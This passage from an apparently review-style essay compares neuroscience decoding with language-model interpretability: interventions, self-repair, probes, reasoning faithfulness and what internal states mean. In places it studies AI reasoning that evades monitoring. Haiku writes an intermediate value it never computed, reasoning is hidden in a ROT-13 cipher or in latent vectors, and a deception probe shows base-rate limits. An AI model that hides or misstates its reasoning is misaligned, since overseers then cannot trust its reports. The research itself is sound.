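A network could pass the addition test without adding $x$ and $y$ at $L_1$. It could store the two numbers side by side and add all three at the end. Copying $L_1$ would then bring over both the 4 and the 5, so the answer is 12 either way. Replacing the whole activation at "Dallas" with the one from "Oakland" could also produce "Sacramento" in a model that only associates cities with capitals, because it amounts to changing the city in the question. Lindsey and colleagues' swap is more informative because they changed the state features and left the features for Dallas alone.

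The problem gets worse if the researcher can choose how to translate activations into the algorithm's variables. If a layer still holds all three numbers separately, one researcher could describe it by the coordinates $(x+y,\; x-y,\; z)$ and swap $x+y$, while another could use $(y+z,\; y-z,\; x)$ and swap $y+z$. Both descriptions would pass every test, although they imply that the network adds the numbers in different orders.

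An unrestricted nonlinear map can match a model's activations to almost any algorithm that gives the right answers. If every input produces a different activation, the map can label each activation with whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs. When a researcher changes that value, the map can convert the new value into an activation that produces the predicted answer. The algorithm would then be in the map, much as a powerful probe can learn its task from the labels instead of reading the answer from the model. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the map simple, testing it on inputs they didn't use to fit it, and checking whether the same kind of map also fits a rival algorithm.

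Interventions can also put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, although these features are never below zero in ordinary use. Suppose a later component responds to a feature of strength $t$ with

$$r = \max(0,\; -t - 1)$$

For any normal value of $t$, the response is zero. If the researcher sets $t$ to −3, the response is 2, and the output may change because of a component that plays no part in the model's usual computation. Interchange interventions are safer because the inserted activation comes from a real run, but the resulting combination can still be unusual, as when Dallas and California are active together. Hu and colleagues also note that patching results can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and measure the effect.

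Later components may compensate for a change, which researchers call self-repair. Hu and colleagues describe work by Rushing and Nanda in which language models partly compensated for removed attention heads, by an amount that varied between inputs. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score for "Austin", and a later head adds nothing while the first is working but adds 2 when it is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 1, a third of what that head contributes in the intact model. A component whose removal has no effect may still contribute to the answer when the model is intact. Measuring the later components as well as the answer would reveal the compensation.

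### When the model writes out its steps

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text can be read without any decoding, but the order in which the steps are written can differ from the order in which they depend on one another. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku started from a target answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead to it. For instance, if the last step of a calculation is to multiply by 5 and the target is 4, a model can write "0.8" as the previous result without having calculated it from the earlier steps.

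Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, asked which written steps a model needs to reach the right answer. They used five reasoning models and kept only maths problems that a model solved with written reasoning but usually failed without it. They then deleted steps one at a time, keeping a deletion if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and could plausibly have written the shortened text. The second condition rules out trivial cases, such as a single step that states the answer.

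The result depends on which steps the researchers try to delete first. When they used gradients to estimate how much each step affected later ones and began with the least influential, 18 to 31% of the steps were left on average, depending on the model and the set of problems. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps by reading the text, 31 to 43% were left, which was worse than the 22 to 33% left by deleting in random order. The gradient method left about 2 to 4 percentage points fewer steps than random order, though in one of the ten comparisons it left more.

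Nikankin and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, on the model's activations at each step to predict whether the step was important or removable. The probe was right at least 80% of the time, where chance was 50%. Gemini was right no more than 60% of the time, even with the full text. The activations at a step can't contain information from later steps, so the probe was predicting the step's importance before the model had written what followed. Its accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model processed a step without the preceding text.

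Comparing the probe with Gemini exaggerates the difference between activations and text, because the probe learned from labelled examples and Gemini had none. Text classifiers trained on the same labels are a fairer comparison, and they also did worse than the probe, so importance does seem easier to read from the activations than from the text. The labels came from the gradient method, which uses the same model's internals, so the researchers checked for circularity by repeating the test with other labels.

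Neither result shows that the model uses a representation of importance to decide what to write. A removable step may also still have affected the answer. If a model writes the same intermediate result twice, deleting either copy leaves the answer intact, so whichever copy the researchers test first will count as removable. This is the same problem as self-repair, except that the backup is in the text.

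### Reading back the explanation

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tests whether a model's stated reasons match its internal state. The model follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before Qwen3-8B wrote its reasoning, a probe of its activations ranked a "speak" case above a "silent" one with a probability of 0.66. A classifier given only the conversation scored 0.63. After the reasoning, the probe's score rose to 0.98. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe scored nearly 1.00 before the model answered.

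The reasoning model appears to reach its decision while it writes. However, by the end of the reasoning, its activations also contain information about the text it has just produced, which may state the decision outright. A probe could recover the decision from this information, just as it could infer Texas from traces of "Dallas".

The problem is clearest for the model's reasons. Mendi and Bent trained probes to identify why the conversation needed help, for instance because someone had made a factual error or used an undefined term. At the end of the reasoning, the activations matched the reason the model had written better than they matched the correct one. Activations from before the reasoning showed little of this agreement with the written reason. The later probe may therefore have been detecting the explanation the model had already written. But the earlier result doesn't prove that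 the model invented the explanation afterwards, since it might really have formed its reason while writing.

Intervening on the reasoning is a better test, provided the control is right. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning short, many of the model's decisions changed. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model towards how it behaves without reasoning, where it decides to speak almost every time. Compared with the filler, keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those made with the full text, so the content did influence the decisions, but only modestly.

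### Reasoning in a cipher or in hidden vectors

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested whether activations could reveal a model's reasoning when readers can't understand its written steps. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Texas" becomes "Grknf". They then gave it 50 questions much like the Dallas one. One asked for the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space. The solution goes from Sally Ride to California to Sacramento.

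Fang and Marks applied the logit lens while the model wrote in cipher. At layers somewhat past the middle, the top word was often the English translation of the word the model was about to complete. They collected these words, removed repeats and had a small language model turn them into a readable paragraph. A larger model then compared the paragraph with the true reasoning, which the researchers could recover by reversing the cipher. The best version kept only words with high logit lens scores. The paraphrasing model could have added plausible steps, as language models do when they decode sentences from brain recordings, but the comparison with the true text should catch many of them.

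This worked partly because the researchers trained the model on enciphered copies of its original English reasoning and changed relatively little of the network, so its middle layers probably still worked in something close to English. Fang and Marks warn that a code emerging during reinforcement learning might not match English as closely.

Recovering the text also doesn't show whether the model followed it. In Fang and Marks's test, the written reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%. So in at least a tenth of cases, the model named the right state without correctly naming the person. It may have identified the person internally or reached the state some other way.

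Some newer architectures leave out the text altogether. Fang and Marks cite two examples. Hao and colleagues train models to reason in a continuous space, where the network's output vector becomes its next input without first turning into a word. Geiping and colleagues repeat part of the network's computation before it produces a word. Both designs replace at least some written steps with a loop:

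$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the hidden vector after $k$ rounds and $F$ is the computation the network repeats. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits to the next step, while a vector of several thousand numbers can carry far more, possibly including several candidate answers. This process leaves no transcript to shorten or replace with filler. Because $h_k$ doesn't have to resemble a word, the logit lens may work less well here than it did on the cipher.

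Interchange interventions still apply. A researcher could take $h_k$ from the Oakland question, insert it into the Dallas question at the same round and see whether the answer changes to Sacramento. But $h_k$ might contain the whole Oakland question as well as the state, California, so copying it might replace the Dallas question entirely. The researcher would have to find the part of the vector that holds the state and swap only that.

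### Approximate interventions on brains

Neuroscientists can't copy a thought of California from one moment of a person's brain activity into another. They can stimulate a region, which affects many neurons at once, or study people and animals with damaged brain tissue. According to Hu and colleagues, such methods have shown that face-selective regions contribute to recognising faces, but not what those regions compute.

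Silencing a region can even mislead researchers about whether it is needed. Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Otchy and others on zebra finches, which are small songbirds. Temporarily silencing one region immediately disrupted the birds' singing, but after permanent damage to the same region, their singing got worse and then recovered. Hu and colleagues argue that sudden silencing disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so the immediate effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does.

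Suppose a downstream circuit needs an input of 4 to work and normally gets 3 from this region and 2 from elsewhere. Silencing the region reduces the input to 2 and the circuit stops, even if the 3 units carried no information about the song. If the circuit later adjusts so that an input of 2 is enough, singing returns. Recovery alone can't prove this explanation, because another region might have taken over. But the result does show that an immediate failure is poor evidence for a region's specific role. A language model with fixed weights can't recover over days, but removing one of its components can push later ones out of their normal range in the same way. Self-repair has the opposite effect and makes a component look less important than it is.

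Combining several interventions can be more informative. In another study that Hu and colleagues describe, Li and others recorded from mice that had to remember, during a short delay, which movement to make. Activity in a motor planning area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, it didn't recover before the delay ended. Either side could evidently maintain the plan and help restore the other. Silencing only one side would have suggested that the memory didn't depend on that area.

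In human studies, researchers often have to rely on natural variation and test whether what they decode predicts what a person does next. Hu and colleagues mention a result in which an object's category could be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. This helps narrow down which signals matter, but the evidence is correlational. A tired person may have a weaker signal and make more mistakes even if one doesn't cause the other.

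Reaction times allow a more specific test. If someone must identify Texas before looking for its capital, the time to answer is roughly

$$T = \tau_1 + \tau_2$$

where $\tau_1$ is the time taken to reach the state and $\tau_2$ the time from there to the capital. When a decoder detects Texas 150 milliseconds later than usual, the answer should also come about 150 milliseconds later. If Texas and Austin come from parallel associations, the delay in detecting Texas shouldn't matter. Lapses of attention could still slow both, so a correlation between the two times isn't proof of a chain.

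Specific errors are harder to explain by inattention. Someone who thinks Dallas is in Oklahoma should answer "Oklahoma City", and a decoder should detect Oklahoma before the answer. Someone who associates Dallas directly with Oklahoma City might also think of Oklahoma, but probably only after reaching the answer. To tell these cases apart, the decoder would have to identify the wrong state on single trials and date it to within a fraction of a second. Recordings fast enough for this are usually too noisy.

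## What decoding shows about meaning

When a decoder outputs "Texas" while someone answers the Dallas question, a researcher might claim that the recording contains information about Texas, that the person's brain uses this information to reach the answer, or that the brain state means Texas rather than something associated with it, such as oil or conversations about Texas. Decoding alone supports only the first claim. An intervention can show that the brain or model uses a state, but researchers can still mislabel what they changed.

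### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists rely on a principle that Ritchie and colleagues call the "decoder's dictum". It holds that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

The case for the dictum starts from the idea that a brain has to read its own code. If neurons in one area represent the tilt of a grating, neurons elsewhere must be able to recover the tilt from their activity. A neuron roughly takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and so does a linear decoder. If a linear decoder can recover the tilt, a neuron probably could too, so the information seems to be in a form the brain can use.

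Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear decoder can be biologically plausible and still use differences that the brain ignores. The dispute over orientation decoding in V1 shows how hard it can be to tell what a decoder is using. Ritchie and colleagues also cite a simulation by Davis and colleagues, in which a decoder reliably found a signal that ordinary analysis had missed. The signal had no distributed pattern, but a researcher could easily have mistaken it for a population code. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* adds that the rule a decoder learns varies from one run of an experiment to the next, so the rule is a poor guide to what the brain uses.

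They conclude that the dictum is false. They seem right that successful decoding isn't strong evidence, but it is still some evidence. If a region represents Texas, some decoder should be able to find Texas there, so successful decoding makes that hypothesis more likely. How much more likely depends on how many other explanations the experiment has ruled out.

In reply to the objection that no scientist really believes the dictum, Ritchie and colleagues list studies and reviews that assume it, including one that defines "explicitly represented" as linearly readable. They also reject the suggestion to trust only the regions where decoding works best, because this would favour V1 over MT+ for motion, even though MT+ specialises in motion. Poor decoding is no more reliable as a guide, since fMRI decoders in macaques failed to identify individual faces from a region whose single neurons distinguish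 them well.

The third suggestion is to require that decoding predict behaviour. Williams and colleagues could decode an object's shape from early visual cortex and from an object-selective area further along, but decoding worked on correct trials and failed on incorrect ones only in the object-selective area. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful evidence, but a region can predict behaviour just because its contents correlate with those of another region that the brain does use.

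One proposal is to test a psychological model of how information in the brain leads to a response. For example, people tend to answer quickly when the evidence is clear. If the brain sorts objects in roughly the way a linear decoder does, people should respond faster to objects whose brain recordings lie far from the decision boundary. *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics* describes this "distance-to-bound" method. Another approach, representational similarity analysis, compares activity patterns with people's judgements of how similar the objects are. When Sha and colleagues did this for pictures of animals and objects, the best match was a continuous scale of animacy rather than two separate categories.

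These tests are harder to pass than ordinary decoding, but Ritchie and colleagues' own objection still applies. A region that sends information to the region the brain relies on, or receives a copy from it, could order the objects the same way.

### Present but not necessarily used

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, applied the distance-to-bound method across the visual system. They used fMRI recordings from two groups of 15 people who had looked at pictures while doing an unrelated task. Separate groups of 50 people sorted the same pictures online as fast as they could. At each location in the brain, the researchers checked whether a decoder could tell two categories apart and whether distance from its boundary predicted the online reaction times:

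| Distinction | Voxels where decoding worked | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (first group) | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate (second group) | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

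Much of the decodable information therefore had no detectable relation to how people sorted the pictures. The link was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. The lack of a link for inanimate objects is odd, because a decoder uses the same boundary for both categories. One explanation is that people look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they find none, so the decoder's two-way choice may not match how people decide.

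A zero in the table doesn't prove that the brain ignores the information. Grootswagers and colleagues point out that the brain might use it in another task or combine it over a larger area. A positive result shows that the information is in a form suitable for use, but the method is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the brain uses it.

The relation to behaviour can also change with the task. In Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025), *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, 29 people viewed photographs of scenes. The researchers could decode the kind of scene from early visual cortex, an object-selective area and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. Distance from the boundary predicted reaction times in the first two but not in the place area. The voxels that predicted behaviour when people sorted scenes as man-made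 or natural hardly overlapped with those that predicted it when people identified specific kinds, such as beaches. In part of the right occipital cortex, people answered more slowly when the category signal was stronger. Singer and colleagues interpret this as interference, but that interpretation needs a separate test because the method had predicted faster answers.

Language models also carry information that their task doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties irrelevant to the task. For example, a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might encode whether the verbs are in the past tense, because the word vectors it started from already encoded tense. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell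 a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

### From an alarm back to a thought

Even an accurate decoder can be wrong most of the times it reports something rare. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for reasoning from brain activity back to a mental process, and the same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose a detector reports Texas in 90% of the moments when a person is thinking of Texas and in 10% of the moments when they aren't. If the person thinks of Texas 5% of the time, the probability that a report is right is

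$$P(\text{Texas} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.32$$

In 1,000 moments, the detector would report Texas correctly 45 times and wrongly 95 times. In a laboratory test where half the trials involve Texas, 90% of the same detector's Texas reports would be correct. To reach 90% in the everyday case, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5%.

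The same applies to the deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of the responses it flagged would be deceptive at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses.

A second detector can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. In the earlier example, each report of Texas multiplies the odds by 9, because a report is nine times as likely when the person is thinking of Texas as when they aren't. Two reports raise the odds from 1 to 19 to 81 to 19, or 81%. But two detectors fitted to the same recordings will often make the same mistakes, and then the second report adds much less.

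This calculation also assumes that researchers labelled the training trials correctly. If every Texas trial showed a map and no other trial did, a map detector would get the same score as a Texas detector.

### What makes a state about Texas

In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard develop this problem with a thought experiment. A neuroscientist scans people as they look at living and non-living things, and trains a decoder to tell the two apart. She dies before publishing, and her notes are lost. A colleague finds the scans and the pictures, and notices that the pictures divide into small and large things. By coincidence, all the small things are alive and all the large ones aren't. She trains a decoder on "small" and "large", and it succeeds using the same patterns of activity. The data don't show whether those patterns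 represent life or size.

A third researcher could add elephants and teaspoons to the pictures. Gessell and colleagues agree that this is the practical answer, but some other property might still correlate with the new categories. Real experiments have the same problem. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019) point out in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time* that earlier distance-to-bound studies of animacy hadn't controlled for shape.

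The choice of label also determines what counts as a mistake. If the decoder puts a cow in the group labeled "non-living", the person's brain may have misrepresented the cow, but if the same group is labeled "large", the classification is correct. To say that a brain got something wrong, researchers need a reason independent of the decoder to think its activity represents one property rather than the other.

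Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what that reason could be. A state, X, might occur in someone both when they deal with Texas itself, for instance by driving across it, and when they hear people talk about it. The counterpart in a language model is active both when a problem depends on the place, as the Dallas question does, and when a text only mentions that someone is talking about Texas.

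A thought can be wrong, just as a fuel gauge can indicate fuel when the tank is empty. The simplest account of meaning, that a state means whatever it reliably occurs with, doesn't allow for this. On that account, X would mean "Texas or talk of Texas", and if X also occurred during talk of Oklahoma, Oklahoma would become part of its meaning. The account does fit spots on the skin, which mean measles only if the person has measles. Jerry Fodor tried to repair the account by proposing that X means Texas if talk of Texas produces X only because Texas does, and not the other way around. This is plausible for someone who has lived in Texas, but a language model is connected to Texas only through text. If text about Texas stopped producing X, nothing would connect X to the place.

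On other accounts, what X means depends on what X is for. A fuel gauge means fuel because its makers installed it to show the fuel level, even if sediment makes it stick. In a brain or a model, evolution, learning or training takes the place of the maker. Many neuroscientists talk this way. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), for example, describe neural patterns as having the function of conveying information about the world. But the history of X in a language model supports both contents. Training presumably kept X because it helped the model predict words such as "Austin". X helped by tracking what people were writing about, which was useful because they were describing a real place. No recording of the finished model can settle which content X has, though saved copies from earlier in training might show which predictions improved when X appeared.

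In a third family of accounts, what X means depends on how the rest of the system uses it. If later steps use X to find a capital or a neighbouring state, they will succeed only if the place in question is Texas, so in those tasks X means Texas. If they use it to keep a conversation on topic, success depends on the subject of the conversation. X might therefore have different contents in different tasks. This account allows for error, because a model that has X active for Tulsa and answers "Austin" has used X as a sign of Texas when the city is in Oklahoma.

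Finally, X might get its content from its relations to other internal states. If the distances between a system's internal states for Texas, Oklahoma and California match the distances on a map, the set of states resembles the map, and X corresponds to Texas. But people often mention neighbouring places together, so the pattern of which places they mention together may also resemble the map. Distances alone can also allow several matches. If four places form a square, there are eight ways to match four internal states to them without changing any distance, so something else has to determine which places at least some of the states correspond to.

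Downstream use seems the most relevant of these accounts for claims about reasoning, because saying that a model reasoned from Texas to Austin is partly a claim about how its next step uses the internal state. The other accounts still matter for deciding whether "Texas" is the right word for that state.

### What a fixed list of labels hides

A decoder can output only the labels it was given. Gessell and colleagues imagine one trained to tell cats from dogs. It relies on features that differ between the two animals, not on those they share, such as being alive and furry. If the differing feature is friendliness, the decoder will label a friendly-looking teddy bear a dog with high confidence, but it will have low confidence about a rabbit, which is much more like both animals.

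The usual way of turning scores into probabilities makes this harder to notice. Suppose a decoder is trained to recognize only Texas and California, and someone is thinking about barbecue. If barbecue scores 2 for Texas and 0 for California, the decoder gives Texas a probability of 88%. A thought about Texas with the same scores would also get 88%. Low confidence is ambiguous too. Scores of 3 and 3 give 50% each, and so do scores of −3 and −3, although the first pair suggests that both contents are present and the second suggests that neither is. In a memory experiment, the same 50% result could therefore occur when someone recalls both items or neither.

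Separate detectors for each label would distinguish these cases, giving about 95% for both labels in the first and 5% for both in the second. Many researchers instead add a neutral category, which also helps, but how much depends on the neutral examples. If these were all about weather and sport, barbecue might still be classified as Texas. Gessell and colleagues add that researchers don't know which features the decoder uses to classify something as neutral.

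The J-lens also has a list of labels, though a very long one, and a natural language autoencoder can write any phrase. More labels make it less likely that the right one is missing, but the system's own categories may not match any human word. For example, a model might have a single internal state for Texas, most of Oklahoma and a few towns in New Mexico, because texts about these places share a vocabulary. A decoder labelled "Texas" would do well, and its errors on Oklahoma would look like noise. A researcher could detect the mismatch by checking whether the errors keep occurring for the same places. A list of all the places covered might describe the internal state better than any name would. The Othello-GPT probes for black and white discs failed in a similar way, although the better labels there, "mine" and "yours", were easy to put into words.

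Methods that start without labels don't fully avoid this problem. Gessell and colleagues describe work by Goddard and others in which different ways of reducing the same data to a few dimensions gave different sets of features. This happens partly because researchers can rotate the axes freely. A picture that scores 3 for "living" and 1 for "size" scores about 2.8 and −1.4 on axes turned by 45 degrees. Both pairs describe the same point, so which axes get names may depend on the researcher's expectations.

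### How far interventions narrow the choice

Hu and colleagues propose a series of principles for moving from measurements to claims about mechanisms:

- **Measurement (0).** Every conclusion depends on how researchers recorded and intervened.
- **Object (1).** The choice to study neurons, directions or circuits is a hypothesis. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode the task after leaving out every neuron that was individually selective for it.
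- **Use (2).** Information that a decoder can recover may play no part in the computation.
- **Role (3).** Showing that a component matters doesn't show what it does.
- **Organization (4).** Researchers also need to find out how the components depend on one another.
- **Invariance (5).** They should check what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, then reconsider the object they started with. Some circuits keep the same algorithm while the components that carry it out change.

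For the Dallas question, a probe that finds Texas doesn't establish whether the model uses that information (principle 2). Replacing Texas with California tests this. If the answer changes to a different capital but is still a capital, the result also begins to show what role the information plays. Studies can address the principles in any order, and a single study may cover only one or two.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies find a component with a causal effect but don't go on to establish its role. They cite work on factual recall in which locating the part of a GPT model that carried a fact didn't reliably show researchers where to edit that fact.

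None of these principles directly addresses what a state means. Hu and colleagues apply "represented" to anything a decoder can recover, which is closer to what this discussion has called "present". But principle 3 bears on meaning, because different contents often imply different roles. Suppose the internal state that a model computes at "Dallas" might mean either "Texas" or "the state whose capital is Austin". The California swap can't separate these, since the answer would be "Sacramento" under either reading. In a better test, the researcher would write a prompt saying that Texas has moved its capital to Houston, then ask for the capital of the state containing Oakland and replace the internal state for California with the one computed at "Dallas". The answer should be "Houston" if that internal state means "Texas", and "Austin" if it means "the state whose capital is Austin". The researcher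 would first have to check that, without any replacement, the model answers "Houston" when asked for the capital of Texas under this premise.

A similar test could show whether the model uses X to represent Texas as a place or as a topic of conversation. A prompt might say that Ann lives in Dallas while Bob is talking about Texas, then ask for the capital of Ann's state in one run and for Bob's topic in another. If replacing X with its California counterpart changes only the answer about Ann, later steps use X for the place. If only the answer about Bob changes, they use it for the topic. If both change, X may serve both purposes, or the swap may have been too broad. Similar experiments could help with the dispute over whether Claude recognises that it is being tested or only recognises test-like wording, which has the same form.

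Interventions can therefore rule out many interpretations of what a state represents, as long as the researcher thinks of the alternatives and finds cases where they predict different effects. They can't separate interpretations whose predicted effects never differ, and they reveal little about why training or evolution produced the state. That uncertainty is tolerable for most questions about reasoning. A model's answer can depend on whether it is tracking the place or the conversation, but a difference that never affects its answers is unlikely to matter to someone trying to predict the model.

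In brains, the alternatives are harder to separate because interventions are less precise. Gessell and colleagues think neuroscientists will need both interventions and better theories. Their example is neurons in visual cortex that respond to bars at a particular angle. In the standard view, these neurons represent orientation. According to predictive coding, the theory that brain areas send forward mainly the part of a signal they didn't predict, the neurons represent a mismatch between expected and actual input. Someone who knew only the standard view might never think to compare the neurons' responses to the same bar when it is expected and when it is a surprise.
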